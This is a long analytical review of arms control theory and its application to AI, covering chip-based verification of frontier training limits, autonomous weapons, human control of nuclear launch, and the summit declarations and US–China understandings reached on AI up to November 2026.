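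Vaynman's main example of risking is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, three months before President Ronald Reagan signed it, his advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had written memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman's example of hedging is the 1999 Lahore Declaration, which India and Pakistan signed after changes of government in both countries.

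In the 2014 dissertation on which the book is based, Vaynman statistically analysed agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. But upheavals are common and agreements are rare, so an agreement is still unlikely after any particular upheaval, even if the relative increase is large.

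We cannot tell from the INF Treaty whether uncertainty was the deciding factor, because Gorbachev was both hard to read and more willing to make concessions than earlier Soviet leaders. A better test would be a new leader who seemed unpredictable at first but turned out to be as hostile as the last one. Political upheaval can also end agreements. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse of the naval treaties to political changes in Germany and Japan.

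### Other explanations

Some sceptics think rivals refuse limits because they want superiority. Trachtenberg (2025) makes this case in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while Russia and China are building up their forces to overturn it, so no treaty can serve all three. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when countries need it least, and a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating.

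Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. In theory, a lopsided treaty could give the stronger side what it would win in an arms race without the expense. The reply is logical, but few governments could sign a treaty that confirmed their inferiority. Trachtenberg's claim that arms control must fail is also too strong. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty when relations were tense and the Soviet Union was violating earlier agreements.

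A second explanation is that hawks in Washington often opposed treaties that presidents wanted. The appendix treats these disputes as disagreements about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much cheating would matter. If inspections had carried no risk, presidents could have demanded as many as they liked, which would have won over opponents who doubted Soviet compliance but not those who wanted to keep the weapons.

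*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) argues that the problem begins before anyone discusses inspections. Both sides may benefit from a deal, but each wants the better terms. A government that seems eager to negotiate invites the other to demand concessions elsewhere, for example over Ukraine, so both hold back. Weisiger adds that today's leaders have had no scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis to convince them that failure would be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this kind of bargaining, because one state makes an offer that the other can only accept or reject.

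Historians also explain the INF Treaty through bargaining power. ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016), an oral history, attributes the treaty to NATO's unity and Gorbachev's conclusion that it was better to give up his missiles than face the new American Pershings in Europe. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, calls the treaty a natural culmination of Reagan's military build-up.

### Telling the explanations apart

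Each explanation implies a different answer to what has to change before rivals agree.

| Main obstacle | What should lead to agreement | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A way to check that exposes few secrets | SALT I, after satellites improved | The United States rejected the landmine ban partly to keep mines in Korea |
| Desire for superiority | Both sides stop expecting to win an arms race | The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after backing the ban | INF Treaty, signed by two rivals in the middle of an arms race |
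| Domestic politics | Leaders no longer need their opponents' votes | The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban | Soviet leaders refused inspections for decades without facing a free vote |
| Who gains more | Forces become more equal, or one side's position weakens | Pakistan blocks talks on fissile material because India has more | The Soviets accepted what Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call a "hugely unequal agreement" |

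The last case is ambiguous, because a government in a weak position might well accept unequal terms. No single explanation covers every row, and several obstacles can occur at once. Inspection seems most important for limits on secret production or possession. It matters less for bans on use, which the model does not cover, and for weapons that a government openly wants to keep.

The best evidence would come from cases in which only the safety of inspections changed. If a new sensor made inspections safer while the leaders and the military balance stayed the same, and the rivals then reached a deal, that would strongly support Coe and Vaynman's argument. If they still refused, something else would have to be the obstacle. Private records are more useful than public statements because governments sometimes argue about inspections for show. According to the appendix, the United States at times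 proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

The end of New START is a recent case in which inspection was probably not the main obstacle. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, and both countries had already accepted its inspections. Before it expired, a Quincy Institute brief proposed that Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin informally agree to keep these caps as a stopgap. Satellites could still have counted launchers, though not the warheads on each missile. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) blames growing international tension for the loss of such agreements.

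## Which conditions favour agreement and where AI stands on them

States have reached almost no agreements on technologies that are hard to inspect because their military and civilian versions look alike and both armed forces and businesses use them widely. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared 24 technologies, expect AI to belong to this group. They are probably right about autonomous weapons, but training the most capable AI models may be an exception, because it takes thousands of specialised chips that governments could in principle count.

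### Two measures of dual use

Almost every technology has military and civilian uses, including the ones states have managed to limit, so dual use alone cannot explain why limits fail. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) therefore measure two things separately.

One condition is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship has armour and heavy guns that no cargo ship carries, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge this from a technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development overlap, how states deploy it, and how quickly a state could turn the civilian version into a weapon. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more inspection rivals need to detect cheating.

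The other factor is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors might learn beyond what they came to check. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, while inspecting a drone factory could reveal the design of many other military and commercial drones.

Some of the 24 technologies changed over time and count more than once, which gives 29 cases.

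| | Few uses | Wide use in the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell** | 2 cases: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology to 1970. Agreements on both | 16 cases, such as warships, aircraft, artillery and lasers. Agreements in many of them |
| **Military use hard to tell** | 6 cases, such as nuclear and chemical technology, early long-range rockets and hypersonic vehicles. Agreements in 3 | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones from 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970. Agreement in 1 |

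When only one measure is unfavourable, states can often work around it. Nuclear plants need intrusive inspections, but the inspectors see little else of military value. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but mentioned no wider military risk. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. For conventional weapons that are easy to recognise, states often relied on their own intelligence or limited inspectors to certain places and times. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

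Long-range rockets offer the best comparison, because the rivals stayed the same while the technology changed. In 1962 US intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it therefore wanted to inspect both space and missile facilities, and Moscow refused. By 1971 space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centres, while missiles sat in hardened silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and SALT I followed. Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe think the visible difference between space rockets and missiles mattered independently. Satellites improved in the same decade that the rockets diverged, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

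The 29 cases support the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves and already knew which ones had agreements. They also count export controls and limits that victors imposed on defeated countries, neither of which requires rivals to trust each other.

### Anti-satellite weapons and the "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of two unfavourable scores a "dead zone", where light inspections would miss cheating and thorough ones would expose too much. Anti-satellite weapons are an example.

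In the 1960s a satellite's purpose was fairly easy to work out. American officials were confident they would notice nuclear weapons in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban them without inspections. During the 1970s military and civilian satellites began to follow similar orbits, and both superpowers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

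The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was civilian but could not work out how the Soviets would verify this. In the early 1980s Secretary of State George Shultz turned down new Soviet proposals because of verification problems. A 1984 report to Congress explained that some systems built for other missions were inherently able to attack satellites, and that inspecting them would reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space. The last round also failed, although by then the same governments had accepted inspections of their missiles.

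Poor relations alone do not explain these failures. The first talks were already stuck before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the superpowers signed SALT II in June that year. The Reagan administration's public arguments about verification deserve some suspicion, because it wanted space-based missile defences that a ban might have restricted. But Carter's officials had called verification "extremely difficult" in an internal meeting in 1977, well before that programme. Bennett's interviewees also suggest that many governments thought the subject concerned only countries with satellites, so few pressed the superpowers to agree.

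Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless count anti-satellite weapons as a success for unwritten restraint. This suggests that Vaynman and Volpe's two measures are better at predicting whether rivals will sign a treaty than whether they will hold back.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour when capabilities are too hard to check. The United States, for example, has committed not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles (Péczeli, 2024, *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*). Other countries can see whether it keeps that commitment without inspecting anything, but they find out about a violation only after the damage is done.

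Biological weapons are the one exception in this group, since the convention that opened for signature in 1972 bans them. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the ban still fits their theory because it has no working verification. But the theory is hard to disprove if both a missing treaty and a weak one count in its favour. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that these technologies rule out most agreements that depend on inspections, but that states can still adopt an unverified ban on a weapon they think they can do without. An unverified ban on some military use of AI is therefore possible, though it might achieve little, as the secret Soviet programme shows.

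### What the lists of conditions have in common

Several scholars have drawn up broader lists of what makes arms control succeed. Scharre and Lamberth summarise six criteria from Sean Watts, a law professor, and eight from Crootof, then propose their own. Bennett derived criteria from interviews and ten treaties.

| Condition that helps | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth | Bennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
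| Low military value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear line between allowed and banned | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few states needed | Not listed | Depends which states join | Yes | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction |
| Cruel or indiscriminate effects | Yes, if wounds are hard to treat | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a humanitarian argument |
| Earlier rules on similar weapons | Not listed | Usually | Yes | Yes |
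| Public pressure | Yes | Yes, but not decisive | Not listed | Yes |
| A way to see whether others comply | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Improves the result but makes agreement harder |

All four lists include low military value as a condition that favours agreement. The crossbow had high military value, and attempts to restrict it failed. Popes banned its use against Christians in 1097 and 1139, perhaps because it let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, but European armies used it widely by the end of the twelfth century.

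The need for a clear line is almost as widely accepted. "No gas" is easy to understand, and a soldier can tell when an enemy has broken the rule. Complicated rules have worked mainly between two countries in peacetime, as in the US-Soviet missile treaties.

Restraint is also easier when fewer parties have to agree. In the extreme case, Japan, a single government could act alone. In 1607 the new Tokugawa rulers required gunsmiths to move to one city and then approved almost no gun orders except their own. Guns nearly disappeared from Japanese warfare for 250 years. But Bennett points out that a treaty that works by stigmatising a weapon needs as many members as possible.

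The lists differ more on what kind of rule to adopt. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans last better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, such as the limits on submarines and on bombing cities, which collapsed in war. Bennett finds that states agree more readily to limits on behaviour than to limits on numbers. Both can be right, since rules on behaviour may be easier to adopt but harder to keep during a war.

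Researchers also disagree somewhat about timing. Bennett finds that nearly all successful treaties responded to a disaster or an urgent threat, with the blinding laser ban as a rare exception. Scharre and Lamberth see advantages in acting before armies depend on a weapon, but add that governments hesitate to give up a weapon whose value they do not yet know.

All of these scholars knew how their cases had turned out when they chose their conditions. This is a particular problem when judging military value, because a weapon that states have given up can easily look useless afterwards. Bennett attributes the success of the chemical weapons ban partly to the weapons' limited usefulness, since they contaminate the battlefield for both sides. Scharre and Lamberth think gas would still be useful, if only because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, and attribute the ban to the horror of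 gas and the fear of retaliation.

The chemical weapons ban also violates several of Bennett's own conditions. Many countries owned the weapons, their ingredients had civilian uses, and the treaty required demanding inspections and set a deadline for destruction. Bennett's interviewees called the ban nothing short of a miracle, and Bennett attributes it to good timing and the support of several powerful states. Because there are so many conditions and so few successes, some combination of conditions will always seem to explain the successes.

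A fair test would score the conditions before the outcome is known. Crootof did this for autonomous weapons in 2015, when she argued that states were unlikely to ban them. Eleven years later, states have not banned them. This is only weak evidence that the conditions predict outcomes, because a forecast of "no treaty" is usually right.

The lists are also mostly about weapons, but Péczeli thinks the main obstacles today are political. The major powers assume the worst about each other's intentions, and each still hopes to gain from competing in new technologies. A favourable technology may therefore be necessary for many agreements but not enough for any of them.

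### The case that AI is among the hardest technologies to control

AI differs from most earlier weapons because it is a general-purpose technology. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise to use no AI in war to a promise by nineteenth-century states to fight without industrial technology. Even willing governments could not have said whether a civilian railway carrying troops broke that promise. States did limit some industrial products, such as poison gas, so by this comparison a general ban on military AI is unworkable, but narrower bans may still be possible.

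*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. These works repeatedly note that AI is software, that it changes quickly and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Governments also lack the kind of shared view of the danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it freely, which has no close parallel for uranium.

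Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the problems of controlling military AI will be insurmountable. They argue that the signs that a system is military will lie deep in its code, and that showing this code to a rival could expose many other systems that use it. This is a reasonable extension of their theory, but their data do not test it, because they left out enabling technologies such as electricity, which only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

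In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most sweeping case against agreements. They argue that arms control depends on counting things, and that AI offers nothing suitable to count. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules, and they want the United States to restrict China's access to chips instead of negotiating an agreement.

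Dodge and Hochberg also point to how badly existing controls on chips work. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking remote access to such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this evidence and that they edited it.

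Their evidence on smuggling is relevant, but it creates a problem for their own proposal. If governments cannot keep track of chips, smugglers will get them past unilateral export controls too, and if governments can, an agreement could be based on counting chips. An agreement would still be harder to enforce than export controls, because the United States would have to verify what China does with chips it already has, as well as refusing to sell it more.

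### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Autonomous weapons do badly on most of the conditions. Armies value them, states dispute the definition, and many countries can make them. A missile that chooses its own target may look the same as one that does not. Inspectors could examine the software, but Scharre and Lamberth note that a government could install a new version across its whole force soon after the inspection.

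They suggest limiting something visible instead. States worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties likewise banned whole classes of missile because some carried nuclear warheads. This rule would be much easier to check but harder to accept, since armies would also lose the small armed drones that people fly by remote control.

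States could also regulate how machines behave where others can observe them. Navies, for example, could agree on how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels, while each country writes its own software. Such rules would require little of the participants and expose few secrets, but they would not address most of the campaigners' concerns about machines killing people.

Conditions are much more favourable for an agreement on AI in nuclear command. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the basic rule that a human must decide whether to launch them is simple. Leaders also have little to gain from handing over that decision. Péczeli argues that the easiest agreements are those that confirm what states have already decided not to do, and this rule fits that description well. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle in November 2024.

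Rivals could not tell whether a government had kept the promise. The line between human and AI decisions is also unclear, because AI that selects which warnings reach a president may shape the decision even though a person gives the order.

Péczeli proposes a related promise not to launch cyber operations against other countries' nuclear forces or command systems. States could not easily verify compliance with this either, so she suggests deterring violations with the threat of a response in kind. But such a response would interfere with a nuclear command system, which is the danger the promise is meant to prevent.

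### Why large training runs might be an exception

Developing frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that relies on this fact. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans.

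A limit on all large training runs would avoid one of the main problems with limiting military AI, because inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for military or civilian use. They would still have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, since the same chips can do both. States would also have to give up civilian benefits, which most arms control treaties have not required.

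The proposed treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is strict enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and start with two seats on its governing council. The agreement would therefore need few parties at first, but it would eventually have to cover every country able to build such a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

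China might also see a limit as a way to preserve the American lead. Hatz cites researchers who blame a similar suspicion for the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Bennett also finds that states resist treaties that seem to keep them behind their rivals. Scher and colleagues instead expect the United States to give up its lead under their treaty, which could make the treaty easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

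### How governments could check chips

Scher and colleagues propose several layers of checks, so that a country would have to evade more than one of them.

| Task | Proposed method | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers | Owners may hide chips |
| Track new chips | Monitoring from the factory onwards | Smuggling, and new factories outside the system |
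| Prevent secret training | No more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites | Better methods may need fewer chips |
| Check what chips are doing | Inspectors on site, later tamper-resistant devices on the chips | The devices are at an early stage |
| Stop banned research | Interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers | Ideas are much harder to observe than equipment |

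*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that finding secret data centres looks difficult, although people often assume that large ones are easy to spot because they use so much electricity. The report recommends tracking the chips themselves, but unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them.

The report also considers limits on the equipment that connects chips to each other. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while a much smaller group can run a finished one. Slow connections between small groups of chips could therefore make large-scale training impractical while still allowing ordinary use. Such limits would work less well if developers learned to train models across chips that exchange little data.

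No country has tested a complete system of this kind on a rival. Inspectors would need regular access to buildings that hold trade secrets and possibly military work, and the risk of exposing such secrets has defeated inspections of other widely used technologies. Automatic devices could reduce this risk by reporting only how a chip is used, but each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. Hatz cites a more hopeful study in which Mauricio Baker (2023) concludes that verification could become about as manageable as it was in past nuclear agreements if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early enough.

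Research limits are probably the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues think they are necessary because better algorithms can make up for less computing power, and only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to develop them. That is few enough to monitor in principle. But monitoring them would intrude far more on individuals than counting chips does, and a small secret team could be hard to find.

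### Negotiating while AI improves

Negotiation takes time, which makes all of this harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a task can be, in the time it takes a skilled human, for a model to still complete it in half of attempts. If, for illustration, this length doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

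The table applies the assumed doubling time and this estimate to three negotiating times.

| Time | Growth in task length | Fall in computing power for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year: median from mandate to adoption, successful talks only | 10 times | 3 times |
| 2 years: the CCW's new deadline for autonomous weapons | 100 times | 9 times |
| 4.5 years: median from mandate, including failed and open talks | Over 30,000 times | 140 times |

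The last row is not a forecast, since the doubling time is an assumption and both rates could change before then. But even the change shown for two years could make a technical limit obsolete before states ratify it. If a model needed 2,000 chips at the start of a 4.5-year negotiation, it might need only about 14 by the end, fewer than the 16 that the proposed treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring.

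Arms control rules based on technical details can leave gaps. In 1899, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas but not gas released from canisters, and Germany used the gap in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that rules for new technologies describe a weapon's purpose instead, as the blinding laser ban does. This is less useful for AI training runs, whose purpose may simply be to build a better model. Scher and colleagues propose letting a standing body change the limits, but governments would then have to accept restrictions they had not negotiated.

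Delay also makes inspection harder. More chips will spread around the world, and governments may build secret facilities once they understand what advanced AI is worth. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, limiting further training will not be enough, and inspectors will also have to monitor how people run it.

Rapid progress could help by producing the kind of shock that has preceded most successful treaties. Hatz describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology, an idea that would have seemed naive at other times. They failed to agree, but the discussion shows how quickly what is politically possible can change. To use such an opening, officials would need to have the technical work ready, which for AI chips would mean starting years before there is any prospect of a treaty.

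The four kinds of AI agreement compare as follows on the main conditions.

| Condition | Ban on autonomous weapons | Rules for autonomous ships near other vessels | Human control of nuclear launch | Limit on frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States give up little | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear line | Disputed | Possible | Clear for launch, less so for warning systems | Clear, but soon out of date |
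| Few states needed | No | Mainly the large navies | Nine | Two to begin with, eventually many |
| Others can check | Hardly | Yes, by watching | No | Perhaps, through chips |
| Checks expose few secrets | No | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Rule survives rapid progress | If it describes a purpose | Probably | Probably | Only with frequent changes |

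## International agreements on AI so far

Of the four AI agreements just compared, the one on human control of nuclear launches looked easiest, and it was the first of them that the United States and China endorsed together. Most other agreements between states on AI are statements of principle issued at summits. Of the twelve main texts since 2023, only the Council of Europe's convention is a binding treaty, and it is not yet in force. None of the twelve limits what a major power may build. AI companies made the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 with the US government, so it is not an agreement between states.

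### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence obliges parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) traces it to 2019, when the organisation's Committee of Ministers made AI a priority and set up a group to study whether a treaty was feasible. A new committee received a mandate to negotiate in 2022. The European Commission deliberately slowed the talks that year because the EU was still writing its own AI Act and had not yet given the Commission negotiating instructions. Serious negotiation began in spring 2023. The ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic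 AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, and it opened for signature that September.

The convention took nearly five years from the first study, about two from the mandate and one from the start of serious talks. By any of these measures it was quick for a binding treaty, but the negotiators had avoided the hardest subjects. The United States wanted rules only for governments' own use of AI, since Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and Britain also pressed for flexibility. The EU accepted a looser text to attract more members, and lost little because the stricter AI Act would apply in Europe anyway. As a result, each party decides for itself how to deal with private companies, and national security uses are exempt. National defence is outside the convention. The treaty shows that states can agree on binding rules for AI, but it is little evidence that they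 would accept binding limits on weapons.

Ratification has been slow. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The United States signed on the opening day, under Joe Biden, but has not ratified. China and Russia have not signed. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027. The convention has been open for signature for 27 months, while the median arms control treaty in SIPRI's list took about 20 months to enter into force, and these treaties often needed many more ratifications.

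Once it is in force, parties will report to each other on what they have done to comply. There will be no inspections.

### Declarations from the AI summits

Britain announced in June 2023 that it would host a summit on AI safety. At that summit, on 1 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on research into the risks, but did not promise to restrict any model.

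Three more summits have followed, each with a different set of signatories. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, but China did not. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit, and the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, again including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration.

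The New Delhi text has about three times as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration but contains much less about catastrophic risk. The agenda had moved from the dangers of advanced models at Bletchley to economic benefits and wider access, which few governments oppose. The larger number of signatories therefore does not show that support for limits has grown.

The summit texts also added to the many existing voluntary principles on AI. According to Hoxtell, the OECD's 38 member states, ten other countries and the EU back the OECD's AI principles. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics applies to all 194 of its members.

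### Declarations on military AI

Two efforts on military AI began in The Hague in February 2023, separately from the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, and the United States proposed a political declaration at the first summit.

The American declaration commits governments to practices such as reviewing weapons for legality, testing systems, training the people who use them, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By November 2023 more than 40 states had endorsed a revised text, and the total later passed 50. China and Russia did not endorse it. The February draft had also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before other governments endorsed the text.

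The REAIM summits have lost the support of the United States and China, the countries that matter most. About 60 governments, including both of them, endorsed a "call to action" at the first summit in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China did.

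The Seoul blueprint included the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China refused to endorse the blueprint, a long multilateral text, but accepted that principle separately in a meeting with the American president two months later. China evidently objected to something else in the blueprint or to the forum. This is a small piece of evidence that a narrow promise between two governments can succeed where a broader one fails.

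### The UN panel and dialogue

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

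These bodies resemble the ICRC's expert meetings on blinding lasers, which came before any negotiation. But the ICRC wanted a ban, whereas the UN panel is not allowed to recommend policies and covers only civilian AI. The United States let the 2025 resolution pass, but in February 2026 only it and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour.

### The United States and China

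Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That month an American official publicly urged China and Russia to promise, as the United States, Britain and France had, that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed this principle in Lima on 16 November 2024, but Russia has not joined them. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that before the Lima meeting China had resisted making a public declaration, and for months had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind.

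Formal talks resumed under Donald Trump in September 2026, this time as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described them as a first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November.

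They announced this in separate statements that used different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese government's statement still called it AI (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). More importantly, neither government explained what would count as an incident. By mid-November, they also had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

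Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

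Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule would affect a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles, and many armed drones now in development, while the second might affect almost nothing, since no government is proposing to let a machine start a war. Bessent's later summary, that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, suggests the second.

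Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with either reading. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The week of the Shenzhen meeting, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. If the Trump administration had accepted the broader rule, it was not yet ready to make it legally binding. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

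### The record so far

The table lists the twelve texts in order, followed by the Shenzhen understanding, for which the governments have published no text. The time for the first summit in the series runs from its announcement, and the time for each later summit runs from the previous one.

| Agreement | Date | Time to text | Joined | US and China | Binding | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
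| REAIM call to action, The Hague | Feb 2023 | First in series | About 60 | Both | No | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 5 months | 28 and the EU | Both | No | None |
| US-led declaration on military AI | Nov 2023 | 9 months | Over 50 | US only | No | None |
| Seoul AI summit statement | May 2024 | 6 months | 27 and the EU | US only | No | None |
| Council of Europe convention | May 2024 | 2 years | 21 signed, 1 ratified | US signed only | Yes, once in force | Reports by parties |
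| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | Sep 2024 | 19 months | About 60 | US only | No | None |
| US–China nuclear statement | Nov 2024 | 6 months | 2 | Both | No | None |
| Paris AI summit statement | Feb 2025 | 9 months | About 60 | China only | No | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | Aug 2025 | 11 months | Adopted without a vote | Both | No | None |
| REAIM text, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | 17 months | 35 | Neither | No | None |
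| New Delhi AI summit declaration | Feb 2026 | 12 months | Over 80 | Both | No | None |
| US–China incident channel | Sep 2026 | 5 days | 2 | Both | No | None |
| *Shenzhen understanding* | Nov 2026 | No text | 2 | Both | No | None |

States agree on non-binding texts quickly. The ten with a measurable start took a median of nine months, and even the slowest took less time than the convention. But many of these intervals depend on when meetings were scheduled, and a host government will usually weaken a text until enough guests accept it. A summit declaration is therefore almost certain to appear in some form, and is weak evidence that states agree on anything difficult.

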